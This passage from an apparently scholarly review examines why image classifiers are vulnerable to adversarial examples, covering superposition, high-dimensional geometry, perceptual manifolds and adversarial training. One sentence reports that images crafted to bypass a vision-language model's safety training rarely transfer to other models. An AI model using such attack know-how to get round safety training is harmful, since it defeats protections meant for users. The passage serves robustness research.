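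Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon". Training a network only to predict labels doesn't favour ears and tails over other patterns that predict equally well. People also decide which changes count as small. To make this precise, they analyse two classes of points with the same normal distribution around opposite centres. The best classifier gives great weight to directions in which the points vary little, because even a slight difference between the classes is reliable there. An attacker limited by ordinary distance can cross that difference with a small change. If the total variance is fixed, the classifier is least vulnerable when the points vary equally in all directions. Vulnerability in this model is a mismatch between how people measure the size of a change and how much the change matters for the label, given the data.

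Whether a predictive but invisible pattern is unintended therefore depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted the highest accuracy on pictures like those in the dataset, the pattern is part of a good solution, since ignoring it would lower accuracy. But the pattern is unintended, however well it predicts, if they wanted a network that recognizes objects by the properties people use. They may have good reasons to want such a network. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network depends on such patterns, no explanation of its decisions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Tsipras and colleagues add that robust networks respond to pixels in ways that look more sensible to human observers.

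An unintended pattern in this second sense still need not be a shortcut. In the case of the pneumonia detector that learned to recognize hospitals, a faint texture in X-rays might come from diseased tissue or from one hospital's scanner. Either way, it could predict pneumonia on new scans from the same hospitals, a small perturbation might reverse it, and a radiologist might not see it. Scans from a new hospital would show which it was, because only a texture from diseased tissue would still be linked to the disease. CIFAR-10.1 is the closest thing to such a test in the work of Ilyas and colleagues, and the patterns remained predictive on it. But its creators tried to imitate the original collection, so it leaves most of the incidental correlations in place.

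## Vulnerability from features that share dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues traced vulnerability to predictive patterns in the data, and Nakkiran traced one case to wrong labels. Vulnerability may also come from the way a network stores features. A network that uses exactly the evidence its designers intended can still fail under a small attack if it has too few dimensions to keep its features separate.

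### How stored features interfere

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. Researchers often assume that a feature, such as the presence of fur, corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. A layer with m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) adds the condition that some decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated tolerance.

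Suppose the features have directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, and are present in an input with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on. The activations are the sum of the directions weighted by the strengths, h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. The network reads feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ, which gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the value the network should read. The second is interference from the other active features, each of which contributes in proportion to its overlap with feature j. If all the directions are at right angles, the interference is zero.

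Interference often does little harm on ordinary inputs, because most features are absent from most inputs. Networks can also learn to subtract a small amount from each readout and set negative results to zero, which removes weak interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain that an attacker can get past this protection by changing many features slightly, choosing the changes so that their effects on one readout all have the same sign. Each effect is negligible, but the sum can be large, and the attacker can do this at every layer.

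A very small network is enough to show the problem. Its task is to say which of four non-negative numbers, x₁ to x₄, is the largest, and it has only two dimensions in which to store them. It arranges the four classes as a cross, with class 1 pointing right, class 2 up, class 3 left and class 4 down. The stored vector is then (x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄), and the scores are

- class 1: x₁ − x₃
- class 2: x₂ − x₄
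- class 3: x₃ − x₁
- class 4: x₄ − x₂

Except for ties, this network is right whenever one or two of the numbers are above zero. If each number is above zero 10% of the time, independently of the others, only about 0.4% of inputs have three or more above zero, so mistakes are rare.

For the input (1, 0.9, 0, 0), class 1 scores 1 and class 2 scores 0.9, so the network correctly answers class 1. Changing the first three numbers by 0.04 each gives (0.96, 0.94, 0.04, 0). The first number is the largest, so the correct answer is still class 1. But class 1 scores 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92 and class 2 scores 0.94, so the network answers class 2. With four dimensions, the scores could be the four numbers themselves, and the same change would leave class 1 ahead by 0.02. To make that network answer class 2, an attacker would have to make x₂ larger than x₁, which would also change the correct answer.

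This task contains no spurious correlation for the network to rely on, since the four numbers are independent and completely determine the answer, and the network uses nothing else. The expression "x₁ − x₃" could be called a shortcut because it works on inputs with few active features and fails on inputs with many, but it fails because the network has too few dimensions to apply the intended rule perfectly. The network therefore belongs in the cell of the two-by-two table for models that are vulnerable without relying on a shortcut.

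### Attacks on a task with a known answer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on a larger version of this task. Each input contains several numbers between 0 and 1 for each of k classes, and most of these numbers are zero. The correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear encoder compresses the input into m dimensions, where m is smaller than k, and a linear decoder computes a score for each class. The trained networks were more than 95% accurate.

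Anyone can recompute the correct answer to this task after an attack, whereas with photographs, researchers have to assume that a small perturbation leaves the label unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the class with the largest sum.

They first derived the best possible attack. Let E be the encoder, and let w_s and w_t be the decoder's directions for the source class s and the target class t. A change δ to the input alters the target's lead over the source by

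(w_t − w_s) · Eδ = δ · Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

If the Euclidean length of δ is at most ε, this is largest when δ points in the same direction as Eᵀ(w_t − w_s). For the cross, an attack from class 1 to class 2 has w_t − w_s = (−1, 1), so the best direction is (−1, +1, +1, −1), which lowers x₁ and x₄ and raises x₂ and x₃. The worked example makes these changes, except that x₄ was already zero and could not go lower.

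In the trained networks, the encoder and decoder used roughly the same direction for each class. The optimal attack therefore changes the inputs for each class i in proportion to wᵢ · (w_t − w_s), the overlap between that class's direction and the difference between the target and source directions. This includes classes that seem unrelated to the attack, such as class 3 in the example.

Stevinson and colleagues then ran PGD and compared the perturbations it found with those the formula predicted, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions scored about 0. Adding a nonlinear step to the decoder made almost no difference. The gradient-free Square Attack reached 0.55 in the largest network.

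Shi and colleagues point out that the attack formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability. The formula holds for any linear network of this form, including one whose features don't overlap, so the high cosines mainly confirm that PGD finds nearly the best direction.

The better evidence comes from removing the overlap. When every class had its own dimension, the networks learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. Any perturbation that changed the answer also changed the correct class. Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2:

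| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Robust accuracy, 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, no attack succeeded under the stricter definition. The robust accuracy figures are still below 100% because they also count answers that were wrong before the attack as errors.

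Adding classes at a fixed width increases the overlap, but it also increases the number of incorrect classes, so the table does not fully isolate the effect of superposition. In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing classes within one network. During training, they kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the interference account predicts.

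### Transfer without a shared shortcut

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to predictive patterns that different networks learn from similar data. Another possible explanation, based on superposition, is that the networks share an arrangement of features.

Suppose a second network also stores the four classes as a cross but puts class 1 opposite class 4 and class 2 opposite class 3. Its scores for classes 1 and 2 are x₁ − x₄ and x₂ − x₃. On the attacked input (0.96, 0.94, 0.04, 0), these scores are 0.96 and 0.90, so it correctly answers class 1. Raising x₃, which helped the attack on the first network, hinders it here by lowering the score for class 2. A third network that keeps the original arrangement but rotates the whole cross has the same scores as the first, so every attack transfers between them. Stevinson and colleagues prove more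 generally that two networks whose encoder and decoder directions differ only by the same rotation or reflection have identical optimal attacks.

They then tested what makes independently trained networks learn similar arrangements. In one condition, the inputs for different classes were independent. In the other two, certain classes tended to be active together, either in pairs or as neighbours in a ring. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' patterns of overlap was 0.18 for independent inputs, 0.47 for pairs and 0.92 for the ring. The attack transfer rate rose in the same order, from 5% to 33% to 98%.

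So a high transfer rate does not show that two networks share a shortcut. The first and third networks in the example are vulnerable to all the same attacks, although both use only the four numbers that define the correct answer. This matters for proposals to use transfer to test which algorithm a model has learned.

The ring condition is less clear-cut. Stevinson and colleagues leave open whether networks merely suppress interference or also use it. A network trained on the ring might place neighbouring classes so that activity in one raises the score of the next, because the two usually occur together. Its answers would then depend partly on an incidental correlation, which is something like a shortcut. Testing the ring-trained networks on independent inputs would help settle this, since a network that relied on the correlation should lose accuracy on them.

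Shared geometry is also not always necessary for transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks on a model's input with attacks directly on its internal representations. Input attacks were likely to transfer, but attacks on representations were unlikely to transfer without an additional sufficient property, such as similar internal geometry. The paper uses this to explain why images designed to bypass one vision-language model's safety training usually fail on other such models, which convert images into internal representations in very different ways.

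### Interference in image classifiers

Superposition is hard to avoid at the output of a large classifier. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers. To study the effect in image models, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10 and other datasets. They put a narrow layer just before the output and varied its width.

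Stevinson and colleagues compared two profiles for each successful attack. The first estimates how much the pixel changes shift each class's score. The second uses only the output weights and measures how much each class's direction overlaps with the difference between the target and source directions. They correlated the two profiles across all classes except the source and target, because the purpose of the attack fixes those two entries in advance. In one attack that changed the model's classification from truck to car, the perturbation also lowered the score for horse and raised it for ship, as predicted from the output weights.

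The table gives their averages for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The last column shows accuracy on pictures with ordinary damage such as blur, noise or weather effects.

| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation between profiles | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
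| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation is strongest where the classes overlap most. ResNet-50 networks had the same trend while staying between 94.5% and 97.2% accurate, so poor accuracy is not the reason. The trend also appeared in vision transformers without a narrow layer. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions those transformers effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

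Part of the trend, however, comes from how the correlation is measured. Every class score is a projection of the narrow layer's activations, so the two profiles match exactly whenever an attack moves those activations along the difference between the target and source directions. A layer of width 2 has only one other independent direction in which the activations can move, while a layer of width 10 has nine. For this reason alone, the correlation should fall somewhat as the layer gets wider.

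The column for accuracy under attack is a bigger difficulty. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is not just a symptom of low capacity, because accuracy on damaged pictures rises and falls with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack barely moves. That seems right. But widening the layer from 2 to 10 also cut the average overlap between class directions from about 0.61 to 0.12, and the networks remained almost as easy to attack. The share of initially correct classifications that survived the attack even fell, from about 20% to 15%. So although overlap at the output helps predict which classes an attack disturbs, it cannot be the main reason these networks fail. Interference in earlier layers might be, but measuring it would require first finding the features there.

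Stevinson and colleagues claim only that their experiments show superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. That may be interference between features in a network with few dimensions to represent them, and something else in a network with more.

Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 place similar classes, such as cat and dog, near each other, and do so consistently across training runs. This shared arrangement disappeared when they started from a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet and a larger dataset. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied at random between runs. On their account, attacks that exploit overlap at the output should transfer less well between such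 networks.

### How adversarial training changes superposition

Gorton and Lewis claim more broadly that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and might be the primary one. If so, training a network to resist attacks should reduce its superposition.

Their small networks are trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, so an attack succeeds by increasing the reconstruction error. The task has no labels and no spurious features. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often features were present, because networks store more features when each is rare. Attacks did more damage to networks that stored more features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks designed to hit one output at a time. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, as in the cross, probably because each feature then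 overlaps with only one other.

Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given level of sparsity. In one comparison, features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often more robust than their superposition would predict, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

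For a realistic test, Gorton and Lewis used four ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and three against ℓ2 attacks of increasing size. Nobody knows the true features of such networks, so they could not measure superposition directly. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the approximation was more accurate for the more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because fewer stored features should be easier to approximate. They also found that PGD increased the number of active dictionary directions in the last stage from about 126 to 351, as expected if the attack spreads across many features.

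These results depend on the indirect measure. Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the approximation error, but adversarial training changes many properties of a network, and some of those changes might make its activations simpler without reducing overlap. Shi and colleagues object that nobody has tested such alternatives. The experiment also varies robustness and observes the effect on superposition. To show that superposition makes real networks vulnerable, researchers would have to vary superposition and observe the effect on robustness, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they cannot do.

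Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used a different measure in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* and got a different answer. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but calculated each dictionary direction's share of the total activation, pᵢ, and from these shares an effective number of features, F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). If five directions have equal shares of the activation, F is 5. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy networks where the true features are known, it had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values.

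Adversarial training sometimes lowered this number and sometimes raised it. On simple two-class tasks it as much as doubled, while on ten-class tasks it fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features when they have spare capacity and by dropping features when they don't.

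This contradicts the simple prediction that robust networks always have less superposition. Interference could still cause vulnerability, because a network could store more features and arrange them so that they interfere less with each other. The results also depend on how well the autoencoders recover a network's real features, which Bereska and colleagues list as a limitation. Shi and colleagues conclude from the conflicting results that shared directions are linked to vulnerability in controlled examples, but that their importance in ordinary deep networks is unresolved.

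Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features a network drops when adversarial training does reduce superposition. He used the same kind of toy network with 100 features, but multiplied 30 of them by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2 to imitate the robust and non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

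The result connects the two explanations of vulnerability, though the design made it likely. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, several times the largest value a weak feature could take. A strong feature is 30 times as large as a weak one, so failing to reproduce it adds about 900 times as much squared error. The result still illustrates that adversarial training can remove features that are not shortcuts. All 70 weak features were part of what the network was supposed to reproduce, and it became more robust by no longer reproducing them.

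## Vulnerability from high-dimensional geometry

Superposition makes a network vulnerable because its layers have too few dimensions. Having many input dimensions may also make it vulnerable. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a 150,528-dimensional space. In such a space, the inputs a classifier gets wrong can take up a tiny share of the volume and still lie close to almost every input.

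### A known rule, almost learned

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task whose correct rule is known exactly. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on, so the intended solution is to measure the point's distance from the centre. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones.

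They then looked for errors using a version of PGD that keeps each point on its own sphere, so that the correct answer cannot change. The nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction is taken as north. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a random point's height above the equator is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere and all its errors lie in a cap around the north pole. In three dimensions, this cap would start at a height of 0.98, far from most points. In 500 dimensions, it starts at a height of 0.104, or 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, so a typical point has to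 move only about 0.1 to reach it.

Any other arrangement of the same amount of error is at least as close to the average point. For a classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance d to the nearest error is therefore at most about

d ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. For n = 500, the limit is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.23 at one error in 10 million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures and different amounts of data. As long as the error rate was high enough to measure, the distances were close to this limit.

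The limit does not depend on how the classifier works. A program could measure the distance from the centre exactly but have a fault that makes it wrong inside one cap covering 1% of the sphere. It would use the intended rule for every correct answer, yet almost every point would be close to an error. No classifier with the same error rate could keep its errors further away on average. Nearby errors in this task therefore reflect the error rate and do not show which rule the classifier uses.

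Gilmer and colleagues also examined the rule learned by a simpler network. After a rotation of the axes, this network assigns a point z to the outer sphere when Σ αᵢzᵢ² is greater than 1. The rule is right for every point on both spheres if each of the 500 coefficients αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned such coefficients and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, 325 coefficients were outside the range, but the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰ because coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out on a random point. An attack on the inner sphere moves the point towards the axes whose coefficients are too high. Even when Gilmer and colleagues started the network with correct coefficients, further training reduced the average loss but introduced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

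It is debatable whether the network with the wrong coefficients relies on a shortcut. In a more extreme case, with 2,000 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues calculate that a network could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴. This network would be using a shortcut, because a point's length in the remaining coordinates predicts its total length only if the data favour no direction. The rule would fail on points with most of their length in the ignored coordinates. The faulty program would also be vulnerable, but it doesn't use a shortcut.

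Vulnerability is not inevitable on the two-spheres task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect, robust classifier for it that links points less than a certain distance apart. Two random points are typically √2 ≈ 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, about 1.64 if they are on different spheres, and about 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere. With a threshold just above 1.41, the inner points form one densely linked group and the outer points remain isolated.

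### Whether photographs force errors to be close

The limit for the spheres assumes that the data are spread evenly in all directions, which is not true of photographs. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the images but is 6.59 away from an image on average. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average, so its errors could be much further away.

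*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) applied this kind of test to standard image collections and concluded that the geometry of the data is not the only reason for vulnerability. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, developed a better way to search for regions that are far from most images. They found that a CIFAR-10 classifier could be wrong on about 5% of images and have only 6.3% within reach of an error at a budget of 8/255, compared with an earlier estimate of 18.1%. Networks with standard training also get about 5% of images wrong, but attacks at that budget succeed on practically all images. The 2021 result proves that a far more robust classifier exists, though not that any known training method could find it.

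Many of a network's errors may be on inputs that would never occur in the data. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used a visual task with a known rule. Errors on ordinary test images were mostly close to the true boundary between the classes, while adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere. When they restricted the attacks to images the task could have produced, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest were mostly close to the true boundary. The sphere network, by contrast, made errors on the same surface its data were drawn from.

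### From errors under noise to the distance of a boundary

Photographs are not evenly spread, but the random noise that researchers add to them is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to relate a network's errors on noisy images to its vulnerability. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance d, and noise changes each pixel value by an independent normal amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. This part is also normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, then μ = 1 − Φ(d/σ), which gives

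d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ = 0.1, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the error rate is 1%, the boundary is about 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values and about 39 for an image with 150,528. The network correctly classifies 99% of the noisy copies of the larger image, although the noise is about 167 times as long as the change an attacker needs. Spread evenly over the larger image, the attacker's change would alter each pixel value by 0.0006, or 0.15 of a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this adding up of tiny changes.

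The boundaries of real networks are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found that the equation worked fairly well for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. From that error rate, the equation predicts that the boundary with the poodle class is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found it at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, an attack found an error at a distance of only 0.024, so the equation gives the rough scale of the distance to an error but not a lower bound.

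Ford and colleagues show that at least half of the noisy copies themselves must lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. The five networks they tested were close to this limit. Adversarial training moved errors further away mainly by reducing the number of errors under noise, although a robust MNIST network was an exception.

So the closeness of adversarial examples needs no special explanation once we know how often a network fails under noise. The failure rate itself still needs explaining, and a shortcut is one possible cause. For example, noise might destroy a fine texture that the network uses instead of an object's shape. But a network might also fail because it never saw noisy images in training, and the equation gives the same distance in both cases.

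### Stable under noise, open to attack

A network can appear stable in tests with random noise and still be easy to attack if an attack needs a much smaller change than noise does. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, call this the "paradox of apparent stability". They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a network on each. In the median problem, their attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images. When the changes were up to five times as long as the smallest attack they had found, at least one of the 2,000 fooled the network on only 2.6% of the images. When the changes were up to ten times as long, at least one fooled it on 41%.

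The contrast between adversarial and random changes is greater for larger images. Adversarial changes could fool a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet on 94.2% of images, but random changes up to ten times as large fooled it on only 2.5% of those images.

Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance that a random change will cross a nearby flat boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. For an ImageNet image and random changes ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, a crossing would be an event about 39 standard deviations from the mean, with a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Since random changes did fool the ResNet-50 on some images, either its boundaries are not flat there or some errors are closer to the image than the ones the attack found.

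The proof requires some distance between the typical input and the boundary. When Sutton and colleagues let this distance shrink to zero as the number of dimensions grew, random changes did cause errors. A network with a good margin on ordinary data can therefore pass a random noise test and still be vulnerable, so passing is poor evidence of robustness. This vulnerability doesn't require a shortcut, because it also occurs when a flat boundary separates two classes by features that really distinguish them.

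Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images moderately improved robustness, while Sutton and colleagues found that it helped little and greatly reduced accuracy.

If input dimension matters, larger versions of the same images should be easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), using 192 networks and three image collections, each at four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed for attacks to succeed on 90% of the correctly classified images. For the most robust networks, this fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between the lowest and highest resolutions.

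Over the same range, however, the number of pixel values rises by a factor of 39, so the Euclidean length of the whole change grows by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6. If the length had stayed the same, as in the flat-boundary picture, the mean squared change per pixel would have fallen 39-fold. Each pixel has to change less at high resolution, but only because the attack can use more pixels.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that the images of each class occupy a share of the space that shrinks at least exponentially with dimension. Proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable usually assume that classes are more spread out. With the measured values, one well-known theorem gives only a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which any probability satisfies. The researchers leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from geometry, the data or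 the networks.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the dimension that matters belongs to the region of image space that a network assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as the set of all images that it confidently puts in that class:

PM = { x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > p₀ }

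Here D is the number of pixel values, p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c for image x, and p₀ is the threshold, usually 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with random noise, repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of c, and stop when that probability passes p₀.

They estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the samples' principal axes:

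(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If k of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. The two-nearest-neighbours estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the probability that the second distance is more than r times the first is r⁻ᵈ, so the two distances become nearly equal as d grows. This estimate is too low for high-dimensional sets unless the number of samples is enormous.

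For CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, the approximate results were:

| Set of images | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | 10 | 20 |
| One class of a standard network | 3,060 | at least 500 |
| One class of the most robust networks, on average | 250 | 150 |

On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50's classes had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment". Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they infer that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would not.

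#### The ellipsoid model

A simple model connects dimension to vulnerability. Salvatore and colleagues treat a class as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid whose centre is a random point in the D-dimensional cube of possible images. Each coordinate of a random image has a variance of 1/12, and so does each coordinate of the centre, so their difference has a variance of 1/6. The D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore add (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers a part R of this, the root mean square of its radii. The expected squared distance is then about

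(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Salvatore and colleagues find that, with D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

But the drop depends on size as well as dimension. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of only 0.01 would still be at a squared distance of almost 512. The remaining distance is also too large to explain ordinary attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 moves the image by only 1.7.

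#### The test on 18 networks

If high dimension causes vulnerability, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional classes, and random images should be further from those classes. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The squared distance from random noise to samples from a class rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional classes to about 600 for the lowest. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognizable. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the recognizable samples were a horse, a dog and a deer, from classes with participation ratios (a measure of dimension) between 80 and 140.

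The relationship is loose, however. A network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000 for its ten classes, and its samples were unrecognizable.

The sampling method also makes the two patterns hard to separate. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the standard network's 3,060. The standard network's samples are essentially the starting noise after a very small change. A more robust network requires a larger change, which replaces more of the noise and can lower the ratio. Because the dimension and the distance come from the same searches, their correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other.

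The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues searched for any image that the networks would assign to a class but used only photographs from the dataset to represent what people recognize. People also recognize drawings of cats and photographs of cats with faint noise on every pixel. The set of images that people would call a cat therefore extends at least slightly in every direction, although probably much less than a network's.

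### Misaligned perception or a shortcut

Salvatore and colleagues make a claim about which images a network classifies as cats, whereas the claim that it learned a shortcut is about how it classifies ordinary photographs correctly.

Their evidence supports a modest version of the first claim. Standard networks confidently assign classes to noise in which people see nothing, and a very small change to random noise is often enough to make a network predict any class. The evidence for exponentially many such images is weaker, because they did not measure volume. In the sphere task, errors covering less than a ten-millionth of the surface were close to typical points, so a region can be near most points without being large. The ten classes of a CIFAR-10 network also cannot each fill most of the space, because the network cannot give one image a probability above 0.9 for two classes.

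The evidence reveals little about shortcuts. An ordinary classifier has to divide its probability among its classes even when an image shows none of them, and standard training does not penalize a confident answer on noise. A network that recognized cats by their shape in every photograph could still give arbitrary answers on noise. Salvatore and colleagues' own control supports this. In CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the set of images accepted for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set accepted for "a photo of a bedroom". The random letters describe nothing, so the high dimension of their set cannot come from a shortcut for recognizing what they describe.

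Salvatore and colleagues also argue that the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues cannot be the whole explanation, because robust networks shrink the entire set of images they accept rather than only ignoring particular features. But a network that stopped responding to faint patterns would also need larger changes to noise before classifying it as a cat, so the shrinkage is compatible with both accounts. A low-dimensional set of accepted images would not rule out a shortcut either. A robust network that recognized ships by the water around them could accept relatively few images as ships, and people might recognize some of them, but it would still fail on a ship in dry dock.

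## Robust models that rely on shortcuts

A network that resists attack but recognizes ships by the water around them belongs in cell c of the two-by-two table, for missed shortcuts. Training a network to resist attack can make it rely more on spurious features, which is a reason to expect such networks. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, derived this effect for a linear model and then looked for it in twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks.

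### Why resisting attack can favour a spurious feature

The linear model predicts a number Y from a list of features X by a weighted sum θ · X, where θ is the list of weights. The true value is Y = θ₀ · X + W, where W is random noise and θ₀ gives weight only to core features. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no information once those are known, so ordinary training with enough data would ignore them. Adversarial training instead minimizes

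L(θ) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (Y − θ · (X + δ))² ]

A change δ shifts the prediction by θ · δ, and the attacker chooses the δ that moves it furthest from Y. The largest possible shift is ε‖θ‖\*, where ‖θ‖\* is the dual norm of the norm that limits the attack. The loss is therefore

L(θ) = E[ ( |Y − θ · X| + ε‖θ‖\* )² ]

This means that the model is penalized for large weights as well as for errors, and the dual norm determines how the size of the weights is measured. For an ℓ2 attack, it is their Euclidean length. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of their absolute values, because the attacker can change every feature by ε at once. An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the changes, so the attacker does best to put the whole change into the feature with the largest weight, and the dual norm is the absolute value of that weight.

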